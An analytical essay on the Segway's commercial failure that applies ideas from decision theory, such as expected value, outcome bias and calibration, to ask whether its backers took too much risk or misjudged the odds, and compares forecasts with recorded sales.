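# The Segway's failure, and whether boldness in making large bets differs from judgement in choosing them

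## What a bet is and how its maker can be judged

The Segway is a two-wheeled, self-balancing electric vehicle that the inventor Dean Kamen launched in December 2001. Engadget describes it as aimed at the middle ground between walking and driving. Kamen predicted that his company would reach $1 billion in sales faster than any company before it. It sold about 140,000 Segways before production ended in July 2020, according to *The Segway rolls into the sunset* (Morris, 2020).

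Does a bold bet that fails on that scale show that the people behind it were too fond of large risks, or that they could not tell a good risk from a bad one? It may show neither, because they may have made a reasonable bet and lost.

### Stakes, odds and expected value

A bet, in decision theorists' broad sense, is a commitment of money, time or reputation whose return depends on an uncertain outcome. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote that "a decision is therefore a bet", in a passage that Baron and Hershey (1988) quote with approval in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, found that managers distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. They have some reason to, since a manager, unlike a roulette player, can often improve the odds after committing the money. But the expected return is calculated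 the same way in both cases.

Suppose an investor can stake $1 million on a venture that has a 10% chance of returning $15 million and otherwise returns nothing. The expected value, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities, is 0.1 × $15 million + 0.9 × $0 = $1.5 million. After subtracting the stake, the investor gains $500,000 on average, despite losing the whole $1 million nine times out of ten. If the chance of success is really 5%, the expected value falls to $750,000 and the investor loses $250,000 on average. Both ventures usually fail, so they look much alike to an outsider.

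### Whether, on what, and how much

The word "bold" can describe three separate decisions: whether to bet at all, what to bet on, and how much to stake. A coin-betting experiment by Haghani and Dewey (2016), reported in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, separates them. They gave $25 each to 61 people, mostly students of economics and finance and young finance professionals, and let them bet on a simulated coin for half an hour. They told players in bold type that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could stake any part of their balance on either side, and they kept what they finished with, up to $250.

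Deciding whether to bet was easy, since each dollar on heads earned an average of 20 cents. Deciding what to bet on should have been just as easy, but 41 of the 61 players bet on tails at some point, and 29 did so more than five times. The players who bet most on tails were more likely to choose it right after a string of heads, as if they thought the string made tails more likely.

Choosing how much to stake is harder, and expected value alone is not enough to decide it. The average return is highest when the player stakes the whole balance on every flip, but a player who does so has only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten flips. The Kelly criterion, a formula from the 1950s, gives the share that makes wealth grow fastest over a long run of bets. For an even-money bet with probability p of winning, that share is 2p − 1. Here it is 20%, which means staking $5 on the first flip, then $6 after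 a win or $4 after a loss. In simulations by Haghani and Dewey, players who always staked between 10% and 20% had a 95% chance of reaching the cap. Staking too little (a constant 5%) or too much (a constant 40%) lowered that chance to about 70%.

The real players did far worse than that. Only 21% reached the cap, 28% went bust, and 18 people put their entire balance on a single flip. They did badly because they switched erratically between very small and very large bets. Their average stake was 15% of the balance, which looks prudent and doesn't show those swings. The players could also see the odds on the screen, whereas the founder of a company can't count on knowing them.

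*Missing the boat or sinking the boat* (Mullins and Forlani, 2005), a study of new ventures, also treats the likelihood of a loss and its size as separate elements of risk. The title's terms come from earlier work on entrepreneurs. Sinking the boat means backing an idea that fails (a false positive), and missing the boat means rejecting one that would have succeeded (a false negative). Someone with little appetite for risk backs few ideas that fail but rejects many that would have succeeded.

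### Appetite and judgement as separate quantities

Appetite is how readily a person makes large bets, whatever their quality. Judgement is skill in telling which bets are worth making and how likely each is to pay off. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions under uncertainty* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) models the two separately. Each bettor acts on a perceived probability, which equals the true probability plus a random error, and bets more when the perceived advantage is larger.

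Say Ann thinks an event has a 30% chance and Ben thinks 20%. They trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, at the midway price of 25 cents. Ann buys κ × (0.30 − 0.25) contracts, where κ (the Greek letter kappa) sets the scale on which she bets. With κ at 1,000 she buys 50. If the true probability is 22%, she loses an average of 3 cents on each contract, or $1.50 in all. When the errors on both sides lean neither high nor low, Ann's mean gain over many such bets is

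κ/4 × (σ²<sub>Ben</sub> − σ²<sub>Ann</sub>),

where σ² is the average squared error in each person's estimates. Aldous and Bruss treat κ as a matter of budget and pay it little attention, but it can equally stand for appetite. The difference between the two errors then fixes whether Ann wins or loses in the long run, and her appetite only multiplies the result. Doubling it doubles the winnings of the better forecaster and the losses of the worse one.

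Aldous and Bruss's model explicitly excludes unlikely events with large consequences, for which squared error is the wrong measure. An attempt to found a new kind of transport is close to that description, so this limit matters for the Segway. The formula shows that appetite and judgement can be separate, but whether they are separate in actual executives has to be measured.

### Calibration and discrimination

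Judgement also has more than one part. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes two properties of a good forecaster, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 30% of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 30% likely happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that will happen than to things that will not.

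A forecaster can have good calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose that ten of 100 proposed ventures will succeed. Merkle and Hartman describe a "base rate judge", who knows only that 10% of such ventures have succeeded in the past and so gives each one a 10% chance. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Another forecaster gives each of the ten future successes a 90% chance and each of the ninety future failures a 60% chance. This forecaster ranks every success above every failure but is far too optimistic about the failures.

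Which of the two an investor should follow depends on the decision. Suppose each venture costs $1 million and a success returns $15 million. An investor who can fund only ten should listen to the ranker, who picks all ten winners and turns $10 million into $150 million. The base rate judge has no grounds for choosing among the ventures, so finds one winner on average and gets back $15 million. Now suppose a success returns only $5 million and the investor can fund all 100. The base rate judge expects each $1 million venture to return $500,000 on average, and stays out. The ranker gives every venture at least a 60% chance of success, so backs all 100, spends $100 million and gets back $50 million.

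A single score can hide this difference. The Brier score is a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. In its simplest form, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The base rate judge scores 0.09 and the ranker 0.325, but the ranker is far more useful to the investor choosing ten ventures. Merkle and Hartman note that when two forecasters have the same average Brier score on the same questions, neither can beat the other on both calibration and discrimination.

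### Three kinds of overconfidence

When a bold bet fails, the usual diagnosis is overconfidence, a word that covers several different errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sort them into three kinds:

- **Overestimation** is rating one's own performance or chance of success too highly. A student who believes she answered five of ten quiz questions correctly, and in fact answered three, has overestimated.
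- **Overplacement** is rating oneself too highly against other people. A student who thinks his score was the best in the class, when half the class beat him, has overplaced himself.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains, for example, the length of the Nile, and such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

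Moore and Healy found that overestimation and overplacement tend to appear on opposite kinds of task, which is evidence against a single overconfident type of person who makes all of these errors together. They gave 82 participants 18 ten-question quizzes, some easy and some very hard. On the hard quizzes, people scored 0.71 on average and believed they had scored 1.50. On the easy ones, they scored 8.86 and believed they had scored 8.64. But people also tend to think they are worse than others on hard tasks and better than others on easy ones.

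Moore and Healy explain how people can misjudge their performance without being vain. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they fill the gaps with what they expected beforehand. Someone who expected to score 5 on a quiz but scored 1 might guess 2 for himself and 3 for the others. He would overestimate his own score and still think he did worse than the rest. Quizzes are very different from companies, but if the pattern carries over, the founder of a very difficult venture could badly overrate its chances without thinking himself better than other founders.

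The size of a bet does not show whether its maker has a large appetite for risk or has misjudged the odds. A person who stakes a fortune because she believes success is 90% likely, when it is 10% likely, has made an error of judgement and may have an ordinary appetite for risk. Someone who stakes the same fortune knowing that the chance is 10% has judged the odds correctly and has a large appetite for risk.

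### Outcome bias

People who look back on a bet know how it turned out, which its maker did not know when making it. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known at the time. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it by giving subjects all the relevant information the decision-maker had and varying only the outcome.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 undergraduates read 15 short medical cases. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded in one version of the case and killed the man in another. The students rated the quality of thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their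 ratings averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias in their own ratings.

The students may have suspected that the doctor knew more than the case disclosed. A later experiment addressed this possibility by using gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take a certain $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which has an expected value of $240. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also lowered their rating of the safe choice from 15.1 to 9.3 when they learned that the gamble would have paid off.

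In another experiment, subjects trusted a decision-maker more after a worse decision that won than after a better one that lost. They imagined a fellow student choosing decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with $20 each for a red card. The student drew first from a mystery deck of unknown make-up and then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. Switching is the weaker choice after a red card, which is a reason to stay with the mystery deck, but it is right after a black card. When both draws were red, 13 subjects became more willing to let the student decide for them again and one became less willing. When both were black, three became more willing and 12 less.

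The first experiment had only twenty undergraduates, but its finding has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a larger effect than the original. The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Professionals with money at stake show a similar pattern. *For What It's Worth* (van Ours, 2025) studied managers replaced mid-season in Europe's five main football leagues and found that clubs responded more to recent results than to underlying indicators of how the team had played.

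Outcomes provide some evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey accept that an observer who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision, and that people can learn something about the odds from a run of similar decisions. How much they can learn from one result depends on the bet. *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026), an Amstat News column for statisticians, names the four combinations of good or bad decisions and good or bad outcomes. The table adds the frequencies for the two $1 million ventures described earlier, each with a payoff of $15 million.

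| | Venture succeeds | Venture fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** (10% chance of success) | Deserved win: 10 in 100 | Bad beat: 90 in 100 |
| **Bad decision** (5% chance of success) | Dumb luck: 5 in 100 | Just deserts: 95 in 100 |

If investors make good and bad decisions equally often, 185 of every 200 ventures fail, and 90 of those failures, or 49%, follow good decisions. Before the result was known, the chance that the decision was good was 50%, so an observer learns almost nothing from the failure. An observer learns somewhat more from a success, since two in three successes follow good decisions. Even after ten failures in a row by an investor who always makes the same kind of decision, there is a 37% chance that the decisions were good. An investor who had given each of those ventures a 90% chance of success could not blame bad luck as plausibly, because the chance of ten straight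 failures would then be one in ten billion.

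## What was forecast for the Segway and what was sold

The Segway began as a by-product of a wheelchair. In the early 1990s DEKA, Kamen's research company in New Hampshire, started work on the iBOT, a motorised wheelchair that could climb stairs and balance upright on two wheels. Its engineers also built a two-wheeled platform that could keep a load level. One engineer jumped on it and found that it carried him forward when he leaned forward and slowed when he leaned back. The team had nicknamed the wheelchair Fred, after Fred Astaire, so they called the new machine Ginger, after his dance partner Ginger Rogers. Dan Kois tells this history in Slate's *This Is Going to Change the World* (2021). Kois has a personal stake in the story, since he was the literary agent for a book about Ginger and thinks he caused the leak that made the machine famous.

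DEKA usually designed products for large manufacturers in return for fees and royalties, according to Ingram's *Segway LLC*, a company history from about 2002. Kamen followed that pattern with the wheelchair, which he sold to Johnson & Johnson in 1995. He planned to manufacture and sell Ginger himself. That meant he would keep most of the profit if people bought it, and carry much of the loss if they didn't. (The iBOT also sold badly, but at Johnson & Johnson's expense.)

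Kamen kept the project secret because he feared that a company like Honda or Ford would copy it. Some employees moved their families to New Hampshire before they had seen the machine, and the marketing staff could not describe it to potential buyers or ask what they thought of it. By 2000 Kamen was spending about $500,000 of his own money on the project each month and had mortgaged his house.

### The financing of 2000

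Kamen raised money from outside investors in the spring of 2000, as the dot-com boom was ending. John Doerr, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins and an early investor in Amazon, flew to New Hampshire to ride the machine. The next day he wrote to thank Kamen for "the scope of your ambition". Kleiner Perkins invested $38 million for about 7.5% of the company. An investment arm of the bank Credit Suisse First Boston invested another $38 million, and other private investors added $12 million, bringing the total to $88 million. This breakdown appears in Taipei Times (2003), which reprints a New York Times report that draws on the journalist Steve Kemper's book *Code Name Ginger*. Other accounts round the total to $90 million.

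If 7.5% of the company cost $38 million, the whole was worth about $507 million. Ingram instead gives a stake of about 7% for each of the two large investors and a valuation of $600 million. Those figures are slightly inconsistent, since $38 million for 7% implies $543 million. Either way, Kamen kept about 85% of the company. He turned down further offers, including $60 million from Steve Jobs of Apple, because he did not want to give up more control.

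Development had cost more than $100 million by the launch, according to Time magazine's December 2001 cover story. That was more than the outside investors had supplied.

### The leak and the unveiling

Kamen had invited Kemper to watch the project from the inside and write a book about it, on condition that he keep the invention secret. In early January 2001, Kois sent publishers a proposal that did not identify the invention, and Kois himself did not know what it was. Harvard Business School Press bought the book for $250,000 anyway. Three days after the deal, on January 9, the news site Inside.com published a story about the invention. Kois now believes the leak began when he sent the proposal to scouts for foreign publishers, who routinely pass such material around.

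Copies of the proposal soon circulated online, including one that veryscarylarry (2001) posted to Usenet that April as *GINGER/IT INFO*. The proposal is written as a series of emails in which Kois plays the sceptic and Kemper gradually wins him over. Kemper later described the exchange to Kois as "smoke and mirrors". The proposal is the earliest source for several of the investors' forecasts, but Kemper and Kois wrote it to sell a book, and the dates on the emails may be invented.

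Journalists and website users guessed that the invention was a hovercraft or an antigravity device. A site devoted to such guesses received 100,000 hits in its first 24 hours. Kamen tried to lower expectations by saying that Ginger showed promise but was not "earth-shattering", though he had told his employees that he had "no doubts at all that this will revolutionize the world". *America at 10 M.P.H.*, a 2004 article in The New Atlantis, quotes both remarks.

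Morris credits Kamen and his team with masterfully building anticipation. This is hard to reconcile with Kois's account of the leak, in which Kamen was beside himself and Kemper's key card stopped working. The publicity around the unveiling was more deliberate. Miller, writing for PR Watch, cites trade press reports that the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller helped create it.

Kamen unveiled the machine on *Good Morning America* on December 3, 2001, under its new name, the Segway. The company planned to sell first to institutions such as the US Postal Service, at about $8,000 a machine. It expected to start selling a consumer model at least a year later, for about $3,000. In February 2002 it offered three special machines in a charity auction on Amazon. It began taking orders from the public late that year at about $5,000, two-thirds more than planned.

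### Forecasts of sales and of capacity

In December 2001, Time reported Doerr's prediction that Segway would be "the fastest outfit in history to reach $1 billion in sales". The wording is the magazine's paraphrase. Morris mistakenly attributed the forecast to Kamen in 2020. Ingram gives its source as a Vanity Fair article, which came out in May 2002, five months after Time's report.

The other numbers people quote about the Segway measure several different things. The table lists the main forecasts, with the earliest source found for each.

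| Who and when | Forecast | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiner Perkins, 2000 | A company worth $5 billion within five years | Value of the company | Book proposal, posted by veryscarylarry |
| Credit Suisse First Boston, 2000 | "more money in its first year than any start-up in history" | Earnings | Book proposal, posted by veryscarylarry |
| Segway's financial director, before launch | $350 million in 2002 | Sales | Kemper's book, quoted in The New Atlantis |
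| Company officials, before launch | Perhaps 100,000 machines in the first year | Sales | Kemper's book, cited in The New Atlantis |
| Company officials, before launch | 2,000 machines a day, or 10,000 in a five-day week | Production | Kemper's book, cited in The New Atlantis |
| Kamen, before launch | 6,000 machines a week | Factory capacity | Slate |
| The company, December 2001 | 40,000 machines a month by the end of 2002 | Factory capacity | Time |
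| Doerr, December 2001 | Fastest company to $1 billion | Sales | Time |
| Kamen, December 2001 | "will be to the car what the car was to the horse and buggy" | Effect on transport | Time |

The factory figures are the easiest to misread because they describe capacity rather than expected sales. A rate of 10,000 a week comes to 520,000 a year, 40,000 a month to 480,000, and 6,000 a week to 312,000. Officials who imagined 2,000 machines leaving the assembly line each day expected to sell perhaps 100,000 in the first year, about a fifth of what that rate would produce. A company that expects fast growth may well build a larger factory than it needs at first. Comparing actual sales with capacity therefore makes the sales forecast look about five times worse than it was.

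Even Kois describes the figure of 6,000 Segways a week inconsistently, first as the number Kamen planned for the factory to be able to make and later as the number people believed they would sell.

Doerr's forecast is roughly consistent with the size of the factory. At the planned price of $3,000, a billion dollars in sales would take about 333,000 machines, which the factory could have produced in a little over eight months at 40,000 a month. The financial director was more cautious, forecasting $350 million in the launch year, which would have left the company $650 million short of Doerr's figure at the end of that year.

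The Taipei Times reported Doerr's prediction that the company could earn $500 billion in profits within three to five years of the first sales. That figure is almost certainly a misprint. Time magazine put the whole transportation industry at a little over $300 billion, so the Segway would have had to earn more in profit than the entire industry took in. The figure also doesn't fit with a company worth $5 billion.

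The line about the horse and buggy can't be scored exactly because it gives no date or quantity. It also sounds more sweeping than the rest of what Kamen told Time. He said people in rich countries would buy a Segway in addition to a car, not instead of one. His greatest hopes were for the developing world, where he thought new cities could keep cars out of their centres. He came closer to a testable forecast when he said he would stake his reputation, money and time on the Segway being, in ten years, "the way many people in many places get around". He added that ending up with "a few billion-dollar niche markets" would be a disappointment.

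### What the company sold

Segway was a private company and did not publish regular sales figures, so the best early counts come from safety recalls. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced the first recall in September 2003, after three people reported falls that low batteries may have caused. The notice, CPSC (2003), covers approximately 6,000 machines sold since March 2002. Southeast Missourian (2003) described these as all the Segways sold up to then.

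The second recall came three years later. CPSC's *Segway Inc. Announces Recall to Repair Segway® Personal Transporters* (2006) covers about 23,500 machines, priced from $4,000 to $5,500. According to the Sun Journal, these were all the machines the company had shipped.

The Space Review's *Of Segways and space*, from 2006, cites Kemper for fewer than 10,000 Segways sold by the summer of 2004. McIntyre, in a list of technology failures for Time, gives 30,000 by the end of 2007. His figure is the weakest of the set because he names no source. The final total of 140,000 comes from a Fast Company report of June 2020, which the Inter Press Service's *Segway, the most hyped invention since the Macintosh, ends production* reproduces.

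| By | Total sold | Average per week since March 2002 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | About 6,000 | About 75 | CPSC |
| Summer 2004 | Fewer than 10,000 | Under 85 | The Space Review |
| September 2006 | About 23,500 | About 100 | CPSC |
| End of 2007 | 30,000 | About 100 | McIntyre |
| July 2020 | About 140,000 | About 150 | Inter Press Service |

Segway's first-year forecasts were about 17 times its actual unit sales and about 12 times its actual revenue. The New Atlantis puts first-year sales at about 6,000 machines and $30 million, against forecasts of perhaps 100,000 machines and $350 million. The gap was probably wider, because the recall notice suggests that the company took about 18 months to sell 6,000 machines. In the company's defence, it had made those forecasts for a launch in 2002, and the public could not place orders until late that year.

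Kois cites a Wired report that a year after the launch, the factory was making only ten Segways a week. That must have been a low point or an underestimate, because the recall figures imply an average of about 75 a week over the first 18 months.

Over the Segway's whole life the average was about 150 a week, so a factory making 10,000 a week would have produced nearly 70 times as many machines as customers bought. At $5,000 each, a billion dollars in sales requires 200,000 machines, which is more than the company ever sold. All 140,000 would have brought in about $700 million at that price, spread over 18 years. At the average pace, the 200,000th sale would have come after about 26 years. (Time did not specify whether Doerr meant sales in a single year or in total. These sums use the total, which is the easier target to reach.)

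The Segway sold faster after the excitement had died down. If McIntyre's figure is right, the company sold 110,000 machines between 2008 and 2020, more than three-quarters of the total. That is about 170 a week, compared with 100 a week before. The Segway settled into a small but steady market. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), quoting the company's president, describes this market as security and police work and, later, holidaymakers in big cities.

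Kamen and his investors had lowered their expectations well before then. By August 2003 Kamen agreed that sales were far below the 40,000 a month the factory could produce, and said that new technologies usually turn out differently than expected. Three years later, in Time's *The Segway Riddle*, he was talking about "certain specific niches". He still hoped to sell to 0.1% of the world's people, or about six million, which would have taken around 800 years at the Segway's average rate of sales.

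In December 2009 Kamen sold the company to Jimi Heselden, a British businessman who had made his fortune selling a new kind of military sandbag. Heselden died the following year when he accidentally rode a Segway off a cliff. An American investment firm, Summit Strategic Investments, bought the company for $9 million in 2013, less than 2% of what Kleiner Perkins had thought it was worth in 2000. Summit sold it to the Chinese company Ninebot in 2015 for more than $75 million. IEEE Spectrum's *The Segway Is Dead But Its Technology and Vision Lives On* traces the business from Heselden to Ninebot.

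Ninebot stopped making the original Segway on July 15, 2020, and laid off 21 employees. By then the machine brought in less than 1.5% of the company's revenue. The brand survived on other products, including electric scooters. Segway-Ninebot told Fortune that it made 70% of the world's shared electric scooters, so the company eventually did well from short-distance city travel, but with a much cheaper machine and under different owners.

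### Who made the bet

The Segway was only partly a chief executive's bet. Kamen was chairman and CEO around the time of the launch, according to IT World Canada's report of the unveiling and a joint press release published by Amazon (2002), but other people were CEO before and after him. He had chosen to make the machine himself, keep it secret and limit outside investment. As the inventor, founder, chairman and owner of about 85% of the company, he could have made the same choices without being chief executive.

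The people Kamen hired to run the business did not last long. According to Kois, Doerr persuaded him to get rid of his CEO and head of marketing within weeks of the leak in January 2001, which suggests that a shareholder with about 7.5% could have considerable influence even if Kamen had the final word. Two presidents and three top marketing executives had left by January 2003, according to Techdirt's *Is Segway Going Anywhere?* (2003). One of the presidents had run Subaru's American business and had come to build a network of dealers. By 2009 the company had gone through nine chief executives. Most of them decided how to sell a machine that Kamen and his engineers had already designed, from a factory that already existed, so the Segway's sales figures are little evidence of any one executive's appetite for risk or judgement.

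Kamen and the investors also risked different things. Kamen had put in years of work, a large part of his own money and his reputation. Kleiner Perkins could lose no more than its $38 million, and it held stakes in many other companies. Still, according to the book proposal, this was the firm's biggest single investment up to then, at the highest valuation it had ever given a new company.

The size of these stakes is some evidence that Kamen and Doerr believed their public forecasts, but both had reasons to sound certain even if they had doubts. Doerr owned a share of the company through his firm and was recruiting his rich and famous friends to the project, and Kamen needed customers, staff and permission to use the pavements. Neither is on record with anything close to a probability, apart from Kamen's "no doubts at all", so it is hard to say how badly either misjudged the odds.

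## Why few people bought a Segway, and what could be seen in 2001

How badly Kamen and Doerr misjudged the odds depends partly on why the Segway failed. A sensible forecaster could have missed a surprise, such as many new laws restricting its use, but if the machine was simply a poor way to make short trips, Kamen and Doerr could have worked that out before building a factory.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Segway* (2019), Clark, Atkinson-Palombo and Garrick blame the Segway's failure on high prices, legal and spatial obstacles, and weak appeal to consumers. Other writers add its weight, batteries, looks and hype. Some of these causes fit the sales record much better than others.

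### Price

The company had planned to sell the Segway for $3,000, but it went on sale to the public at about $5,000. According to Dan Kois in Slate, Kamen had believed for years that the price didn't matter, and he had no market research to test that belief.

The extra $2,000 probably explains only part of the shortfall. Officials forecast perhaps 100,000 first-year sales, but actual sales were about 6,000. If the forecast assumed the $3,000 price, price alone could explain the gap only if each 1% increase cut sales by about 5.5%. Buyers sometimes react that strongly when a cheap substitute is available, but such a strong response would be unusual.

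A cheaper Segway would have been a good test of whether price kept buyers away, and there may have been one. In the summer of 2004 The New Atlantis reported that the cheapest models cost nearly $3,000. Over the next two years the company sold roughly 120 machines a week, up from fewer than 85 but still far below the forecasts. However, the 2006 recall notice lists the lowest price as $4,000, so the magazine may have been mistaken.

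When petrol reached $4 a gallon in June 2008, the company reported its best sales ever, and some dealers sold 25% more than a year earlier, according to Slate's *Whatever happened to the revolution in personal transportation promised by the Segway?* People seem to have bought more Segways when driving became expensive, but a 25% increase on sales of 100 a week is only 25 more machines a week.

Doerr defended the price by pointing out to Time that the first personal computers had cost $3,000 to $5,000. But the people who bought those computers had no cheaper way to get one, while Segway's customers had plenty of cheaper ways to get around. The police in the company's home city of Manchester, New Hampshire, ordered four Segways and didn't use them much. Their mountain bikes were cheaper and lighter and never ran out of power.

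### Weight and batteries

At the launch, Time reported that the Segway weighed 65 or 80 pounds, depending on the model, and could travel about 17 miles on level ground. Later figures were worse. CNU, an association of urban planners and designers, put the weight at 70 to 95 pounds in the spring of 2002, and The New Atlantis put the range at five to twelve miles.

In Slate, Kois blames over-engineering. DEKA's engineers, who were used to making medical devices, gave each Segway two motors and two batteries in case one failed. The extra weight drained the batteries faster, and riders couldn't easily swap in a fresh one because the engineers had sealed the compartment to keep water out. William Sahlman, a Harvard professor who invested in the company, told Kois that the engineers made the kickstand from soft plastic so that it would break off if it dropped down during a ride. He said owners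 leaned on it and broke it within a week, and that replacing it took a special wrench and 45 minutes.

Even five miles is plenty for the trips of ten or twelve blocks that Kamen had in mind, so range can't have put off many people who wanted a Segway for such trips. The limited range was a bigger handicap for police officers on patrol all day. The Segway's weight, 80 pounds, was a problem for anyone with steps at the front door or a train to catch. Few train commuters would have carried one, though by 2018 office workers in San Francisco were getting off commuter trains carrying kick scooters, skateboards and hoverboards, according to the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Scooters, Segways™, and Skateboards* (2018).

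### Pavement law

Most states' laws would have classed the Segway as a motor vehicle and confined it to the road. Steins (2002), in *Segway Rules Are Changing*, reported that the company feared this would be a "death warrant" and had already spent $741,000 on lobbying and publicity to prevent it.

The campaign succeeded. By that April, between six and 20 states had changed their laws, depending on the count, and Washington, DC, was due to consider the question by the end of the year. By December the total was 32 states, according to *Cities Embrace The Segway -- Except One* (Steins, 2002). *The Best Segue for Segway* (MIT Technology Review, 2003) credits publicity, carefully controlled demonstrations and the wording of the bills. Most of them referred to "electronic personal assistive mobility devices", which many people mistook for electric wheelchairs.

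About half of the states that allowed the Segway let their cities opt out. The best-known holdout was San Francisco. In November 2002 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2002) passed an ordinance banning Segways from all the city's pavements and from public transit stations and vehicles. Tom Ammiano, a supervisor who supported the ban, told CBS News that the machines injured people and gave pedestrians too little warning, and that hiring expensive lobbyists had backfired on the company. Segway officials replied that they had tested the machine for 100,000 hours on city streets without an injury.

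Bans don't seem to have been the main obstacle, because the Segway sold poorly even where it was legal. Even if the 32 states that allowed it held only half the country's potential buyers, and nobody bought one elsewhere, lifting every ban would only have doubled first-year sales to about 12,000, less than an eighth of the forecast. This estimate is rough, and bans in a few dense cities may have prevented more sales than you would expect from their populations. But pavement laws don't apply inside warehouses and factories, and companies didn't buy many Segways for those either.

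Even where lobbyists won permission for Segways to use the pavement, riders had to share its limited space with pedestrians. At its top speed of 12.5 miles an hour, a Segway moves about four times as fast as someone walking. MIT Technology Review complained that the company had done little to find out what a crowded pavement would be like with several Segways on it. CP&DR, a California planning newsletter, noted the same lack of data in December 2002 and quoted an argument for letting Segways use bikeways and slow streets. By 2009 most states allowed them on both pavements and slow roads, but Slate pointed out that year that pedestrians didn't welcome them and that drivers were likely to treat them as badly as they treated cyclists.

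### Looks and hype

Riders said strangers shouted "Get a bike!" at them. Comedy writers put self-important television characters on Segways, and *Paul Blart: Mall Cop*, a film about a security guard who rides one, made $146 million in 2009. The film can't have caused the slow start, because the Segway had already been selling badly for years, and if anything, sales picked up after the film came out.

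How riders looked probably put off some private buyers. It explains the lack of corporate orders less well, because a warehouse manager has little reason to care whether the staff look cool. The extra height that made riders conspicuous was even an advantage for mall guards. One told Slate that another eight inches let him see over anybody in a crowded food court.

Kois suspects that the hype of 2001 did serious damage, and Sahlman agrees that the Segway had no chance of living up to it. People had imagined a hovercraft but saw a machine with two wheels and a handlebar. In the week of the unveiling, Reason's *A Scooter?* called it innovative but "still, just a scooter", and questioned why investors had been so impressed when children were already riding Razor push scooters everywhere.

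But disappointment wears off, so if it had been the main obstacle, sales should have climbed steeply once people had forgotten about the hovercraft they had expected. They rose by only about 70 machines a week. The hype must also have brought the company some customers, since few start-ups get their first product onto the cover of Time. Hype better explains why the Segway became famous for failing, since a little-known company might have been quite pleased to sell 6,000 expensive new machines in 18 months.

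### The missing trip

Kamen argued that a Segway turned a 30-minute walk into a ten-minute ride. A bicycle does the same, since a 30-minute walk is about a mile and a half, which a cyclist covers in nine minutes at a leisurely ten miles an hour. For several thousand dollars more than a bicycle, a Segway buyer got a vehicle that needed no pedalling and, in many places, could be ridden on the pavement.

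A Segway saves less time on shorter trips. Ten blocks is roughly half a mile, which takes about ten minutes on foot and three by Segway, and the rider then has to find somewhere to leave it. On longer trips, a car is faster, keeps out the rain and carries passengers. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Lessons from the Awkward Life and Death of the Segway* similarly notes that the Segway cost as much as a used car but left its rider exposed to the weather.

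The Segway's most promising use was the "last mile" between a railway station and a workplace, where a commuter has no car and may have left the bicycle at home. *Bridging the Last Mile* (Shaheen and Finson, 2003) studied its potential for this trip. From August 2005 to December 2006, a field test at Pleasant Hill station, east of San Francisco, offered shared Segways, electric bicycles and ordinary bicycles to people who worked nearby. *EasyConnect* (Shaheen and Rodier, 2008) reports that the test served 36 employees. That isn't many for 17 months, though a small trial may not have had room for more.

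The Segway's actual customers also suggest that the trip was the problem. A mall guard has to move slowly through a crowd and stop often, which is awkward on a bicycle. The security company IPC had 90 Segways at 40 sites by 2009. Tour operators could charge for the novelty of the ride. Some disabled people, including a group of veterans, preferred the Segway to a wheelchair because it avoided the stigma and could cross rougher ground. The Segway was better than the alternatives for these customers, but there weren't enough of them to keep the factory busy.

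The best-supported cause is therefore that people had no trip that called for a Segway, and this is hard to separate from the price. For most journeys the Segway was worth little more to its owner than a bicycle, and it cost thousands of dollars more. Techdirt's *Why Segway Failed To Reshape The World* (2009) attributes the failure to a focus on invention rather than innovation. That is a fair description, because the engineers solved the problem of balance for people who could already ride bicycles.

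### The meeting with Jobs and Bezos

Kamen heard several of these objections about a year before the launch. In the autumn of 2000, Doerr arranged for him and his staff to show the machine to Steve Jobs and to Jeff Bezos, the head of Amazon, at a hotel near San Francisco airport. Kemper was in the room. (Elmer-DeWitt (2008), in *Behind the scenes*, and ZURB's *What Steve Jobs is like in a meeting* both date the meeting to 2001. That must be wrong, because Kemper's account of it was the sample chapter in the book proposal that Kois sent to publishers on January 2, 2001.)

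Tim Adams, who was giving the pitch, asked the guests to save their questions until the end of each presentation. Jobs replied that he couldn't just sit there. He had lain awake worrying about the plan to launch two models, the Metro and the Pro. He said Apple had offered the iMac in only one colour for the first seven months so that staff and customers had a single thing to focus on.

Doerr then asked what people thought of the design. "I think it sucks!" Jobs said. He said the shape was neither innovative nor elegant and that such an original machine shouldn't look so traditional. He thought an outside design firm could do much better.

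Bezos was more worried about the law. He told Kamen's team, "You have a product so revolutionary you'll have no problem selling it," but he asked, according to Kemper's book, whether people would be allowed to use it. He suggested starting in Singapore, where the company would have to convince only one "philosopher king" to get four million testers.

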